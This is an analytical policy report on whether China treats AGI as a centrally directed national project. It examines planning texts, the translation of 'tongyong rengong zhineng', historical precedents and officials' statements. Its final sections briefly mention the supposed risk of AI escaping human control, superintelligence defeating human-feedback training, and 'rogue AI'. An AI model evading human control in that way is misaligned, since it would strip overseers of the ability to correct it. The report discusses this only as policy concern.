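# Is China Pursuing AGI as a Centrally Directed National Project?

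## What would a national AGI project look like?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* defines it as human-level performance across most cognitive tasks, and some company leaders set a lower bar. Superintelligence, which is further off, is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

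Most attempts to reach AGI now start from large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and, with further training, to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, the billions of numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can run or adapt it. Training and running models takes compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Developers link tens of thousands of these chips or more for the largest models.

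American politicians and AI companies often say that China is racing the United States to AGI, and some Americans want their own government to respond with a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Whether China is racing depends on what it wants. The Chinese state may have made AGI a national goal and be steering money, chips and companies towards it. Or some Chinese companies may want AGI while officials want AI for factories, hospitals and public services. Bequelin (2026) argues in *Shooting the Suns* that talk of a race obscures how differently China's state and society approach the technology. Judging between these accounts requires some idea of what a centrally directed project looks like in China, which depends on how the country is run.

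### From a phrase in Beijing to a programme in Shandong

The Chinese Communist Party, led by General Secretary Xi Jinping, rules China, and the government works under it. Below Xi is the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior officials, whose smaller Standing Committee makes the most important decisions. The State Council, the cabinet led by Premier Li Qiang, turns the Party's decisions into policy through its ministries. Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* describes the intended division of labour for technology: the Party leadership sets goals, Party commissions coordinate, ministries write the programmes and manage research money, laboratories and firms do the work, and local governments provide sites and support.

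Xi has tightened the Party's control over this machinery. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) describes how, over a decade, he placed a series of Party commissions above the ministries. In March 2023 the Party added one for science and technology, which took over the top-level design of science policy from the State Council.

Provinces and cities still have considerable latitude. They compete for talent and investment in the sectors the central government has favoured. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums up the arrangement with an official slogan: the government builds the stage, and enterprises put on the show.

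"AI Plus", the government's programme for putting AI to use across the economy and society, shows how this works. The phrase was in the premier's annual report by 2024, and the State Council set out a full programme in August 2025. *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes what followed. Officials issued separate plans for manufacturing, transport and resource recycling. Chongqing, a municipality in the south-west, wrote its own five-year AI plan, emphasising robots and industry-specific AI agents. More than 30 national "pilot bases" opened for firms to try out applications. At one of them, in the Shandong city of Jinan, Inspur Yunzhou is preparing 20 demonstrations of AI in industrial software.

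Lower officials and companies decide for themselves which projects fit a broad policy phrase, so the same phrase can cover very different work. The top leadership keeps a veto. A specialist on Chinese AI told the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, that senior leaders are the "ultimate backstop" who can stop anything they know about and oppose, but mostly have no opinion on the details of regulation or on which model architecture is best. Beijing therefore readily permits many projects but directs fewer of them. China's nuclear weapons programme is the classic example of a project it directed.

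### Two Bombs, One Satellite

The Chinese term for concentrating the country's resources on one state goal is the "whole-nation system" (*juguo tizhi*, 举国体制). Officials apply it to Olympic training as well as weapons. Its model is the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" programme, which ran from the 1950s to 1970 and included missile development. Naughton and colleagues identify the two bombs as the atomic and hydrogen bombs, but *China's 'Two Bombs and One Satellite' legacy fuels nuclear, space advancement* (Gao, 2024), an article from a Chinese state broadcaster, counts the intercontinental missile as the second.

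Mao Zedong decided in 1955 that China would build nuclear weapons, and in 1958 he said that ten years should be enough. The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Circular concerning the Transfer of Cadres and Workers* (1956) first moved staff into atomic energy work. The committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961) went much further. It gave the nuclear ministry 86 senior scientific and industrial staff, 14 directors and Party secretaries from factories and mines, about 50 medical researchers and doctors, a technical school from each of two other ministries, and a shaft-digging team from the coal ministry. It also took a sanatorium from the trade union federation, assigned two universities to train specialists, and told planners to hand over several equipment factories and make others serve the nuclear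 ministry first.

In 1962, after the break with the Soviet Union, the Party created the Central Special Commission and gave it authority to overcome the divisions between ministries. Zhou Enlai, the premier, chaired it and reported to Mao and the Politburo Standing Committee. According to Naughton and colleagues, it coordinated 26 ministries and 900 separate entities. Zhou also controlled small details. ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from M. Taylor Fravel's history of Chinese military strategy, describes him supervising the preparations over a special telephone line between his office and the test site, and restricting knowledge of the date to eight people. The commission debated whether to test in October 1964 or the following spring, and Mao chose October.

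The project also had first claim on scarce goods. Guidelines of July 1958, which *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes from an earlier history, said that other projects would have to "take second place". But China was very poor. The essay puts the programme's cost at about 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, and notes that many of the programme's staff went hungry in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. Central direction covered the project's goal, people and materials, but much less of the physics. The essay credits the marshal in charge, Nie Rongzhen, with leaving day-to-day research to the scientists.

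The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, had much the same structure. One authority, the US Army under General Leslie Groves, ran it with public money and high wartime priority for materials. The main difference was how it used industry. Groves contracted with private companies such as DuPont, which built and operated plants for the government. Mao's China had almost no private industry left, and its leaders could transfer a factory from one ministry to another. China today has large private technology companies, so in this respect a Chinese AGI project would have to look more like the American precedent than the Chinese one.

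Chinese officials know that the old method does not fit a market economy. Since 2019 the Party has promoted a "new-style" whole-nation system. In Naughton and colleagues' reconstruction, the government sets a target, usually a finished product, and makes a lead organisation responsible for it. That organisation forms a consortium and assigns the work through contracts and competitions. One consortium, for a type of high-frequency chip, has 21 members under a state electronics group, only two of them private firms.

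By 2023 there were perhaps fifty such national projects and hundreds of local ones. In *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, Groenewegen-Lau (2024) found no public evidence that Beijing was concentrating the nation's resources on a shortlist, and judged fifty technologies too many to concentrate on. At least one Chinese policy researcher, Li Zhe, has warned against applying the whole-nation system too broadly, since it generally does not suit open-ended frontier research or innovation for market competition. Much of the work on AGI is one of these two kinds. An official who invokes the system for AI may therefore mean a project on the scale of the atomic bomb program or another consortium.

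### Six tests

The two bomb programmes suggest six tests for a centrally directed AGI project. These tests were devised for this report, and neither Beijing nor Washington uses them.

1. Leaders name AGI as a goal. Mao said what he wanted and roughly when. A mention of AGI in a long list of technologies would count for much less.
2. One body has authority over it, and can overrule ministries as Zhou's commission could.
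3. The state concentrates public money on it. Spending on AI in general, or on chips that serve many purposes, does not meet this test by itself.
4. The state pools compute for it. Chips are to AGI roughly what uranium and specialised factories were to the bomb, and a state in earnest would gather them up.
5. The state tells companies what to research. Subsidies and licensing rules influence companies, but they fall short of an assignment.
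6. Other aims give way when they conflict with it. Those aims might include political control of information, the use of home-made chips, or quick returns for industry.

A state could meet some of these tests and fail others. It could announce AGI as a goal but leave the work to private firms, or pool compute for weapons research without pursuing AGI. The sixth test is the best evidence of commitment, because giving something up for a goal is much harder for a government than announcing it. However, outsiders can apply that test only when a conflict becomes visible.

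All six are about intent, not capability. A government might badly want AGI but lack the chips to build it, and a company might build a frontier model in a country whose leaders mainly want better logistics. Some facts about capability can still be evidence of intent. A shortage of chips shows little about what a government wants, but how it allocates the chips it has may show a good deal.

Secrecy limits what these tests can show, because Chinese authorities generally classify the organisational details of whole-nation projects and can hide a large one. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a secret, government-run effort to copy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Huawei, the electronics company, coordinates thousands of engineers at firms and state institutes across the country. Recruits at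 the Shenzhen laboratory worked under false names. By early 2025 the project had a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light, though it had not yet made a working chip. The account relies heavily on anonymous sources, some of whom compared the project to the Manhattan Project. If they are right, China still runs projects that would pass several of the six tests, although the goal of this one is chipmaking rather than AGI.

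The same case suggests that secret projects are hard to hide completely. Reuters could also draw on patent filings, government documents about signing bonuses, and a research institute's public advertisement offering "uncapped" salaries. An AGI project would need huge amounts of chips and electricity and many well-known researchers, so it would probably leave more traces than a laboratory in Shenzhen. The lack of public evidence therefore makes such a project less likely, but does not rule it out.

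### The Believer and the Skeptic

In April 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published a debate between two invented characters over whether China is racing to beat the United States to AGI. The Believer thinks it is, while the Skeptic doubts both the focus and the urgency. They argue over whether policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the leading laboratories think it is feasible and near, whether investors are funding it, and whether the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek earlier that year had changed the answer.

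Their exchange on compute shows how hard it is to infer intent from capability. The Skeptic observes that no Chinese company is building clusters of 100,000 chips. The Believer blames American export controls and says China would build the clusters if it had the chips. The Skeptic replies that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but left them scattered across small sites, with many underused. On this view, nobody believed in AGI enough to gather them in one place. The reply has force, but a chip count doesn't measure how good each chip is or how well the chips work together.

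ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. It found no central push and no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. It also criticized the question for treating China as a single actor, describing the country as a "patchwork" in which some founders dreamed of AGI, officials wanted practical results, and investors hesitated. ChinaTalk wrote both sides itself, so its verdict is a judgement on the public arguments of the time. Its standard for a believer was also demanding: someone who expects AI to surpass people across essentially all relevant cognitive domains within years rather than decades. A government could fail that standard and still run a long-term AGI project, much as Mao allowed ten years for the bomb.

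The newsletter judged only intent and warned that its judgment could become outdated. It suggested watching for the government or major investors to radically centralise resources while changing their tone in public. Tone began to shift within months, at least among companies. Afra reported in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* that in September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the next step. ChinaTalk's introduction to the piece pointed to a simpler motive for such talk, which is that investors reward it.

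By 2026 the government's language had changed as well. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a guest essay for the same newsletter, Qian took the new Five-Year Plan as a sign of real interest in AGI and described Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She saw a movement of scientists and companies gaining influence with top leaders, but no Manhattan Project. She also cautioned against relying on official vocabulary, because Chinese labs can automate AI research, which many Americans see as the path to AGI, without using the term AGI.

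## Do China's national plans make AGI a goal?

Four official texts matter most here. The State Council issued an AI strategy in 2017 and the AI Plus programme in August 2025. The summary of an April 2023 Politburo meeting included one sentence about general AI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, is the most authoritative of the four and sets the country's priorities until 2030.

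Much of the argument over these texts concerns one Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. *Tongyong* means "general" or "in common use", so the whole term can mean AGI. It can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that handles many kinds of task, unlike one that only reads X-rays or recognises faces. ChatGPT was already general-purpose AI in this sense when it was released, so a government could want a great deal of general-purpose AI without wanting AGI.

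### World leadership by 2030

In its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017, the State Council set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. According to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

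This is a goal of national leadership, which a country could reach without AGI. The plan mostly proposes familiar uses for AI, in areas such as factories, hospitals, farms, city management and defence. The State Council praised the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces", the idea behind the whole-nation system, but it also told officials to follow the market and let companies lead in choosing technical routes.

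The plan comes closest to mentioning AGI in its research lists. One passage on theory describes a future "hybrid" intelligence whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The phrase is striking for 2017, but the passage is about people and machines working together and gives no date.

The disputed term itself also seems to appear in the plan. DigiChina translates one item as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) translates what appears to be the same item as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, concludes that general intelligence was a research target from the start.

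The difference is partly grammatical. *Tongyong* can describe either the intelligence, which gives "theories of general AI", or the models, which gives "general models of AI". The Chinese phrase alone doesn't show which is meant, but its position favours the second, more modest reading. It comes last in a list of big-data topics, after decision-making with incomplete information, in the first of eight areas of basic theory. A state that had just adopted AGI as a national goal would probably not put it there. Johnson also writes in the same article that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI.

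### One sentence after the charging stations

The Politburo took up the term in late April 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide translates the official summary as saying that China should attach importance to "the development of general artificial intelligence", build an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. Heide called this the first Politburo readout to promote such systems, and noted that translators render the Chinese term as "AGI", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

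Journalists mostly chose the first. Jiang and Feng, of the *South China Morning Post*, wrote that China's leaders had gone public with concerns about AGI. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* said this was apparently the first time "AGI" had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi. Two months later, *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023), in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, also quoted the Politburo as calling for "artificial general intelligence".

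The Politburo may well have meant general-purpose AI rather than AGI. The meeting was its regular quarterly review of the economy, and the sentence before the one on AI concerned electric vehicles, charging stations and the power grid. ChatGPT had just succeeded, which gave leaders an obvious reason to encourage Chinese firms to build something similar. Much official writing about technology also uses *tongyong* to mean "general-purpose". The usual term for a general-purpose large model, as opposed to one made for banks or steelworks, is *tongyong da moxing*.

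Local officials' next steps also support this reading. Within weeks the city of Beijing published two documents with the term in their titles. Heide's summary of them mostly lists what companies need to build large language models. The city would pool and subsidise computing power through Alibaba's cloud business and a supercomputing centre, collect training data through a partnership with nine initial members, and have independent bodies develop tests for the models. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" application competition for more than 120 enterprises, according to Johnson, and Anhui province co-hosted another within days. Competitions to find industrial uses for "general AI" make most sense if the term refers to technology that already exists.

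The same sentence can also be read as a reference to AGI. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* is the usual Chinese equivalent of "artificial general intelligence", and educated readers in 2023 would have known it in that sense. When the state-run *Economic Daily* quoted the Politburo's statement, it defined the term, according to Heide, as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A versatile tool could have universality, but autonomy and creativity suggest something closer to a mind. The Beijing city government also wanted research that Johnson quotes as "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. If the term meant only the large models that companies were already building, the city would hardly need new paths to it.

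The economic setting and the local measures suggest that the term's immediate meaning in 2023 was more likely general-purpose AI, especially large models. But this context does not settle the question. The *Economic Daily* definition includes no comparison with human ability that would rule AGI in or out, and the Politburo may have liked a term that covered both the chatbots of the time and whatever came after them. Under either meaning, "attach importance to" is a mild instruction, and the summary did not set a target or assign the work to any ministry.

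### AI Plus and the 90% target

The State Council's AI Plus document of August 2025 is much longer and more specific. *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. The State Council addressed the original to every province and ministry. "Opinions" in this context are policy instructions that officials are expected to act on.

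Its best-known targets are for adoption. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and by 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society". The smart devices include cars, phones, computers, household appliances, wearables and robots. Households buying new phones could therefore help meet the targets, and China could reach 90% with AI no better than that of 2025.

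The State Council's document does not use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (artificial general intelligence). In a passage on improving models, the State Council asked for basic theory, new model architectures and "multi-path technology exploration". It also wanted breakthroughs in very large computing clusters and encouraged researchers to enter AI's "uncharted territories". All this would help someone trying to build AGI, but it would also serve other purposes, such as making hospital software cheaper and more reliable.

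A follow-up policy on manufacturing, which CSET also translated, focuses more on application. It promotes the deep use of "three to five general purpose large models" in that sector, alongside specialised models for every industry. "General purpose" is clearly the right translation here, because the policy contrasts these models with ones built for a single industry.

Johnson, by contrast, argues that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark" by building its AI Plus programme on agents and large models. This argument works only if agents and large models count as AGI. By that definition, much of the world is already pursuing AGI, including companies that give their staff chatbots, and the term no longer distinguishes a project to build human-level AI from a campaign to sell software.

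### "Explore" in the 15th Five-Year Plan

AI was one item among many in China's five-year plan of 2021, but it is a main theme of the plan of March 2026, which mentions it far more often. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, gives a count of 30 for the new plan.

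The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions general AI in only one clause, at the end of a sentence encouraging work on agents, robots and other technologies, in a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. In the Chinese text of Sinocism's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a bilingual edition, the clause is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which means "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a full English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, has "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". "Actively" makes the commitment sound firmer, but no Chinese word in the Sinocism text corresponds to it. That text appears to be the draft that delegates received before the final vote.

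Translators disagreed over this clause as well. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, preferred "general-purpose AI". In her view, the Chinese term describes a tool with general uses, while American definitions of AGI emphasise human-like intelligence. AI Safety in China used "AGI" but warned that the Chinese expression does not necessarily have the same connotations. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* read the clause as a reference to AGI and called it the first explicit one in a major national policy document, though it would be the second if Johnson's reading of the 2017 research list is correct.

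The plan's next sentence offers evidence for both readings. It promotes "general large models" alongside industry-specific ones, using *tongyong* in its everyday sense. This supports Costigan's reading, because the word probably doesn't change meaning from one sentence to the next. (Its meaning can vary, though, since elsewhere the plan uses it to describe a "universal" quantum computer.) But general-purpose models already existed in 2026, and Chinese companies were publishing some of the best open-weight ones. The plan treats those models as products to promote and general AI as something to find a way towards, so the reading "general-purpose AI" is hard to defend if it means only current models. The clause on general AI most likely refers to a future system more general than today's, without committing the state to the human-level standard that Americans usually have in mind.

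Chinese plans use a fairly stable set of verbs, and the 15th Five-Year Plan has enough examples to show what some of them mean. "Explore" (*tansuo*, 探索) usually goes with arrangements that officials want to try before settling on a form, such as longer funding cycles for basic research, prizes in place of up-front subsidies, and computing facilities abroad. "Accelerate" (*jiakuai*, 加快) usually means that the direction is settled and officials should move faster, as with satellite internet and the national computing hubs. Planners use *lunzheng* (论证), to study whether and how to proceed, for large projects that still need a decision, such as a lunar research station and a canal route that would carry southern water north.

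These verbs are no formal code. The planners also want to "accelerate exploration" of new model architectures, which combines two of them. Still, the differences are large when one sets general AI beside other technologies in the same plan:

| Technology | What the planners commit to |
|---|---|
| General AI | Explore development paths |
| Very large AI computing clusters | Study whether to build them |
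| Humanoid robots | Set up training environments, accelerate upgrading and commercialisation |
| Quantum computers | Develop a fault-tolerant universal machine |
| Integrated circuits | Take "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" |

Chips receive the strongest language. They come first in a list of technologies in which the planners want breakthroughs along the entire production chain, ahead of machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The section's title refers to winning a battle. A separate box lists goals for the chip industry, including better advanced manufacturing processes, high-performance processors, high-density memory, and new semiconductor materials such as gallium oxide. Trivium China observed that the planners never define "extraordinary measures", although an article in a Party School journal cited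 foreign examples such as American chip subsidies. The secret lithography effort that Reuters described would fit the phrase well.

Robots also get more detailed treatment than general AI. "Embodied intelligence", the Chinese label for AI that controls a physical body, is listed among the industries of the future with quantum technology, fusion power and brain-computer interfaces. It has its own entry, which covers training environments, software, components and the sale of humanoid robots. An official in a manufacturing province could quickly turn that entry into a programme, but would find it harder to do so with the wording on general AI, "explore development paths".

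The planners use firmer verbs, however, for things that AGI would need. In the same section, they want to "accelerate" breakthroughs in basic AI theory and research into more efficient ways of training models. In an earlier box, they commit to developing high-performance AI chips. In a box on brain science, after a list of medical aims, they promise to "build" a brain-inspired general intelligence system (构建类脑通用智能系统). "Build" is much stronger than "explore", and "general intelligence" seems to mean more than a better chatbot. This appears to be the most ambitious phrase about general intelligence in the technology chapters, but the commentaries by Trivium China and AI Safety in China don't discuss it. The planners set no date, budget or performance standard for the system, and its place under brain science suggests a research programme rather than the centre of national AI policy.

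### Expecting AGI by 2030

The plan's technology chapters set no deadline for general AI, and its table of 20 main indicators has no entry for model capability or computing power. The closest indicator is the core digital industries' share of the economy, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. Some indicators in the table are binding on officials, but this one is only a forecast.

The social targets look equally ordinary. Planners expect urban unemployment to stay below 5.5% and want incomes to grow in step with the economy. They do worry about AI's effect on jobs. The newsletter AI Safety in China notes repeated passages on monitoring the labour market, retraining workers and helping people find work, as well as hopes that AI will create jobs. The only concrete examples of AI's dangers the newsletter found were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

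This plan sets out what every ministry and province should prepare for, which is the gradual spread of a useful technology. Leaders who expected AGI before 2030 would have good reason to write a different plan, because they would need to consider mass unemployment and how to control the systems themselves. Official plans tend to project stability, and a government could keep alarming forecasts for private meetings, but then the plan would not prepare ministries and provinces for what the leaders expected.

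The government's 2026 annual work report, which the premier delivered at the same session of the legislature, did not mention AGI. It focused on AI Plus, agents and open-source models. Costigan concluded that AGI was interesting enough to include in the five-year plan but not urgent enough for the annual report.

### Johnson's two pillars

Johnson makes the most developed argument that these plans amount to an AGI project. He writes that Beijing's strategy has two "inseparable" pillars: breakthroughs in the most advanced general models, and their use throughout the economy. In his account, use brings revenue and political support, and breakthroughs bring independence from foreign technology. An observer who sees AI used in factories and hospitals and concludes that Beijing doesn't care about AGI has therefore seen only half of the strategy. He describes the result as "a single, state-directed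 project of geoeconomic power".

Part of this is persuasive. A country can pursue both diffusion and AGI by subsidising AI in factories while funding researchers to look for something more general. Companies that sell AI services earn money for research and learn from customers where their models fail. Johnson also published in October 2025, five months before the Five-Year Plan came out. The term he considered central was absent from AI Plus but later appeared in the country's main planning document, which is roughly the direction he predicted.

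Johnson's account is harder to reconcile with how little the planners said. He expected "more prescriptive targets on compute, model capability, and agent deployment". The Five-Year Plan has no such target among its main indicators, and it proposes only exploration of general AI. That is strangely modest for something at the centre of national strategy, given that the same planners demanded decisive breakthroughs in chips. Secrecy could in principle explain this, but Johnson's case rests on public documents, so he can't also rely on what they leave out.

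His method also makes the thesis difficult to disprove, because he counts official mentions of general AI as evidence and often finds AGI implied where officials don't mention it. He argues that Xi's 2018 speech on AI "presupposed AGI ambitions" without using the term, and that a Politburo session in April 2025 amounted to a "tacit endorsement". Helen Toner of CSET noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that the official summary of that session mentioned neither AGI nor general-purpose AI. Elsewhere he takes an industry ministry's support for "general large models" as proof that AGI had entered industrial strategy. This is the translation problem again, since the ministry was contrasting general models with industry-specific ones.

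The label "state-directed" is also doubtful. In the DigiChina forum, Ben Murphy of CSET pointed to the plan's chapter on companies, which would give leading firms more freedom to decide on technical routes, partners and spending in state-funded projects. The planners want companies to take part in national programmes, but with more discretion than a factory had under Zhou Enlai's commission.

### Diffusion and self-reliance

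Concordia AI and Trivium China read the plans more simply. Concordia says the 15th Five-Year Plan is about deploying AI. The state first secures foundations such as chips, computing facilities, data and algorithms, then uses AI to raise productivity across industries. Concordia also found that many of the plan's phrases repeat AI Plus almost word for word. Trivium China puts more weight on technological self-reliance and describes chips as a generational national project. Both regard the word "explore" as a hedge. Trivium China suggests that Beijing may doubt that ever-larger language models are the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept.

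This reading accounts for the adoption targets, the long lists of applications and the urgent language about chips. A change in a favourite official phrase also supports it. In 2017 the State Council wanted China to occupy "the commanding heights of AI technology". In 2026 the planners wanted to seize the commanding heights of AI's *industrial applications*. They were still interested in research, since another part of the plan applies the phrase to science and technology as a whole, but they put use first when they described the purpose of the national AI programme.

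The aim of spreading existing AI explains less well why the AGI clause is there at all. The State Council had written an entire AI programme without the term seven months earlier, so the planners could easily have left it out again, but someone chose to include it. Spreading existing AI also does not require new model architectures, basic theory, or a brain-inspired general intelligence system. The aim of self-reliance explains some of this work, because a country that depends on foreign ideas is vulnerable in much the same way as one that depends on foreign chips. But it explains the pursuit of domestic chips much better than the pursuit of a brain-inspired system.

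Plans that focus on applying AI can still be ambitious. AI Plus includes a programme for using AI to speed up scientific discovery, and the 2026 plan repeats it. If AI becomes good enough to do research, that programme could lead towards AGI whether or not officials use the word. Qian gives a similar warning about Chinese labs that automate AI research.

Even so, diffusion and self-reliance describe the priorities in these documents better than Johnson's fused project does, because they explain where the planners used numbers and their strongest wording. By March 2026 national plans had approved general AI as a subject of research. They gave it no deadline, no measure of success and no priority over other goals for resources, so it falls well short of the kind of goal Mao set for the bomb.

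## What have Xi Jinping and other senior officials said about AGI?

Statements by Chinese officials about AI differ greatly in authority. A speech by Xi sets the line for everyone below him. A Politburo summary records what the top leaders have approved together, though it is short and heavily edited. A minister's signed article shows what one ministry wants within its own field. *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, prints essays by officials, researchers and pseudonymous writers, so an essay there is acceptable to the Party but not necessarily its policy. Scientists who advise the government have the least authority, though they can speculate more freely than any of these sources.

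The audience matters too. Leaders at Davos or at a conference in Shanghai are partly trying to persuade foreigners, while *Qiushi* essays are mainly meant to tell Party members how to think about a subject.

### Xi Jinping

Xi has led two Politburo study sessions on AI, where the leaders hear an expert lecture before he speaks. At the first, in October 2018, he linked AI to winning the initiative in global technological competition and said it had a "leading goose" effect, meaning it pulls other industries along. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) still quoted that line in a *Qiushi* survey of the AI industry in April 2026. Yu Xiaohui (2026), in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI"), sums up Xi's message as a "strategic question" about whether China can seize the opportunities of the current technological revolution. Xi was plainly thinking about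 national power, which he expected to come from industry.

The second session took place in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's success. In the official summary, Xi called for self-reliance, an emphasis on applications, and a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software. He admitted that China was weak in basic theory and core technologies, and he wanted AI to remain safe, reliable and controllable. He also referred to the new-style whole-nation system, the closest he has come to describing AI as a national project. If Johnson's claim of a "tacit endorsement" of AGI has any basis, it is probably this phrase. But Xi wanted to concentrate resources on chips and software, which China would need for almost any use of AI.

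In early 2026, according to a personal newsletter by Zhao Minglan (赵明兰), Xi told ministers and provincial leaders that AI was a change on the scale of the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If the report is accurate, the comparison suggests that Xi expected AI's benefits to come mainly from wide use. Countries gained from steam and electricity mostly by using them widely, rather than by inventing them first. A leader who expected a single decisive breakthrough would more naturally compare AI to the atomic bomb.

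Xi's fullest recent statement on AI is his keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026) quotes it at length. Xi said that AI "should become a trustworthy tool for humanity" and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it under human control. He encouraged open-source development and wanted AI to serve "all sectors of the economy and society". He promised help for poorer countries and called for a global framework of rules under the United Nations.

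Xi came closest to discussing AGI when he asked the conference how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think. This is the first of four questions from Xi that Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) lists in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). The other three concern ethics, the gap between rich and poor countries, and safety when algorithms take part in decisions. A thinking machine need not be AGI, and Xi didn't say that China should build one. None of the passages quoted by Xue and Chen or Zhong Yan mentions AGI, superintelligence or a race.

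The conference had many foreign guests, so its cooperative tone is weak evidence of what Xi wants, and he had talked about competition when he addressed the Politburo in 2018. His concern about risk is harder to dismiss as diplomacy because he has also expressed it to a domestic audience. Wen Ping (2026), in *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever be a human tool"), reports that on 8 July, nine days before the conference opened, Xi told a meeting of Chinese scientists that AI's "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly evident. His known remarks on AI at home also include a complaint in July 2025 that provinces were copying each other's projects. His known remarks to foreign and domestic audiences do not mention AGI.

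### Li Qiang, Ding Xuexiang and Gao Wen

Premier Li Qiang has talked mostly about human control of AI and access to it. At Davos in January 2024 he said that people must control machines and not the reverse. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025 he proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Both speeches were for foreign audiences, but he said no more about AGI in his annual report to China's own legislature in March 2026.

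Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke at Davos in January 2025 against unrestrained international competition in AI. If he meant it, his remark contradicts the claim that China is racing. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, saying that a driver who can't rely on them can't accelerate with confidence. So he wanted China to go fast, and he presented safety as a condition for doing so. He spoke a few days after the United States tightened its rules on exporting AI chips, which gave China an interest in slowing the competition because it would have fewer chips.

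The scientist Gao Wen came much closer to the language of AGI in a February 2025 article. He described a move from "weak" AI, which handles particular tasks, to "strong" AI, which has broader and more human-like abilities. Gao lectured the Politburo at its 2018 session and directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, so China's leaders have heard from someone who takes this idea seriously. But he was describing where he thought the technology was heading, and he has no power to make strong AI a national goal. Xi didn't use Gao's terms in his remarks at the 2025 session.

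Another scientist, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted more caution. The *People's Daily* (人民日报, 2026) interviewed him about superintelligence in February 2026, and *China Daily* carried the interview in English (*Superintelligence development*, 2026). Zeng argued that today's method of training models on human feedback would probably fail with a superintelligent system. He preferred to slow down a little and lay firm foundations for safety. The Party's main newspaper printed his views, but Zeng, like Gao, was giving his own opinion.

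### Chen Yixin's warning

On 13 September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an article about American AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chen wrote that these models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for much stronger AI security.

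He was worried about political threats as well as hacking. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) quotes him on "cognitive warfare against China" and on threats to "political security, institutional security and ideological security". VandeHei concludes that Beijing is not very worried about rogue AI that could end humanity and mainly fears AI turning against the regime.

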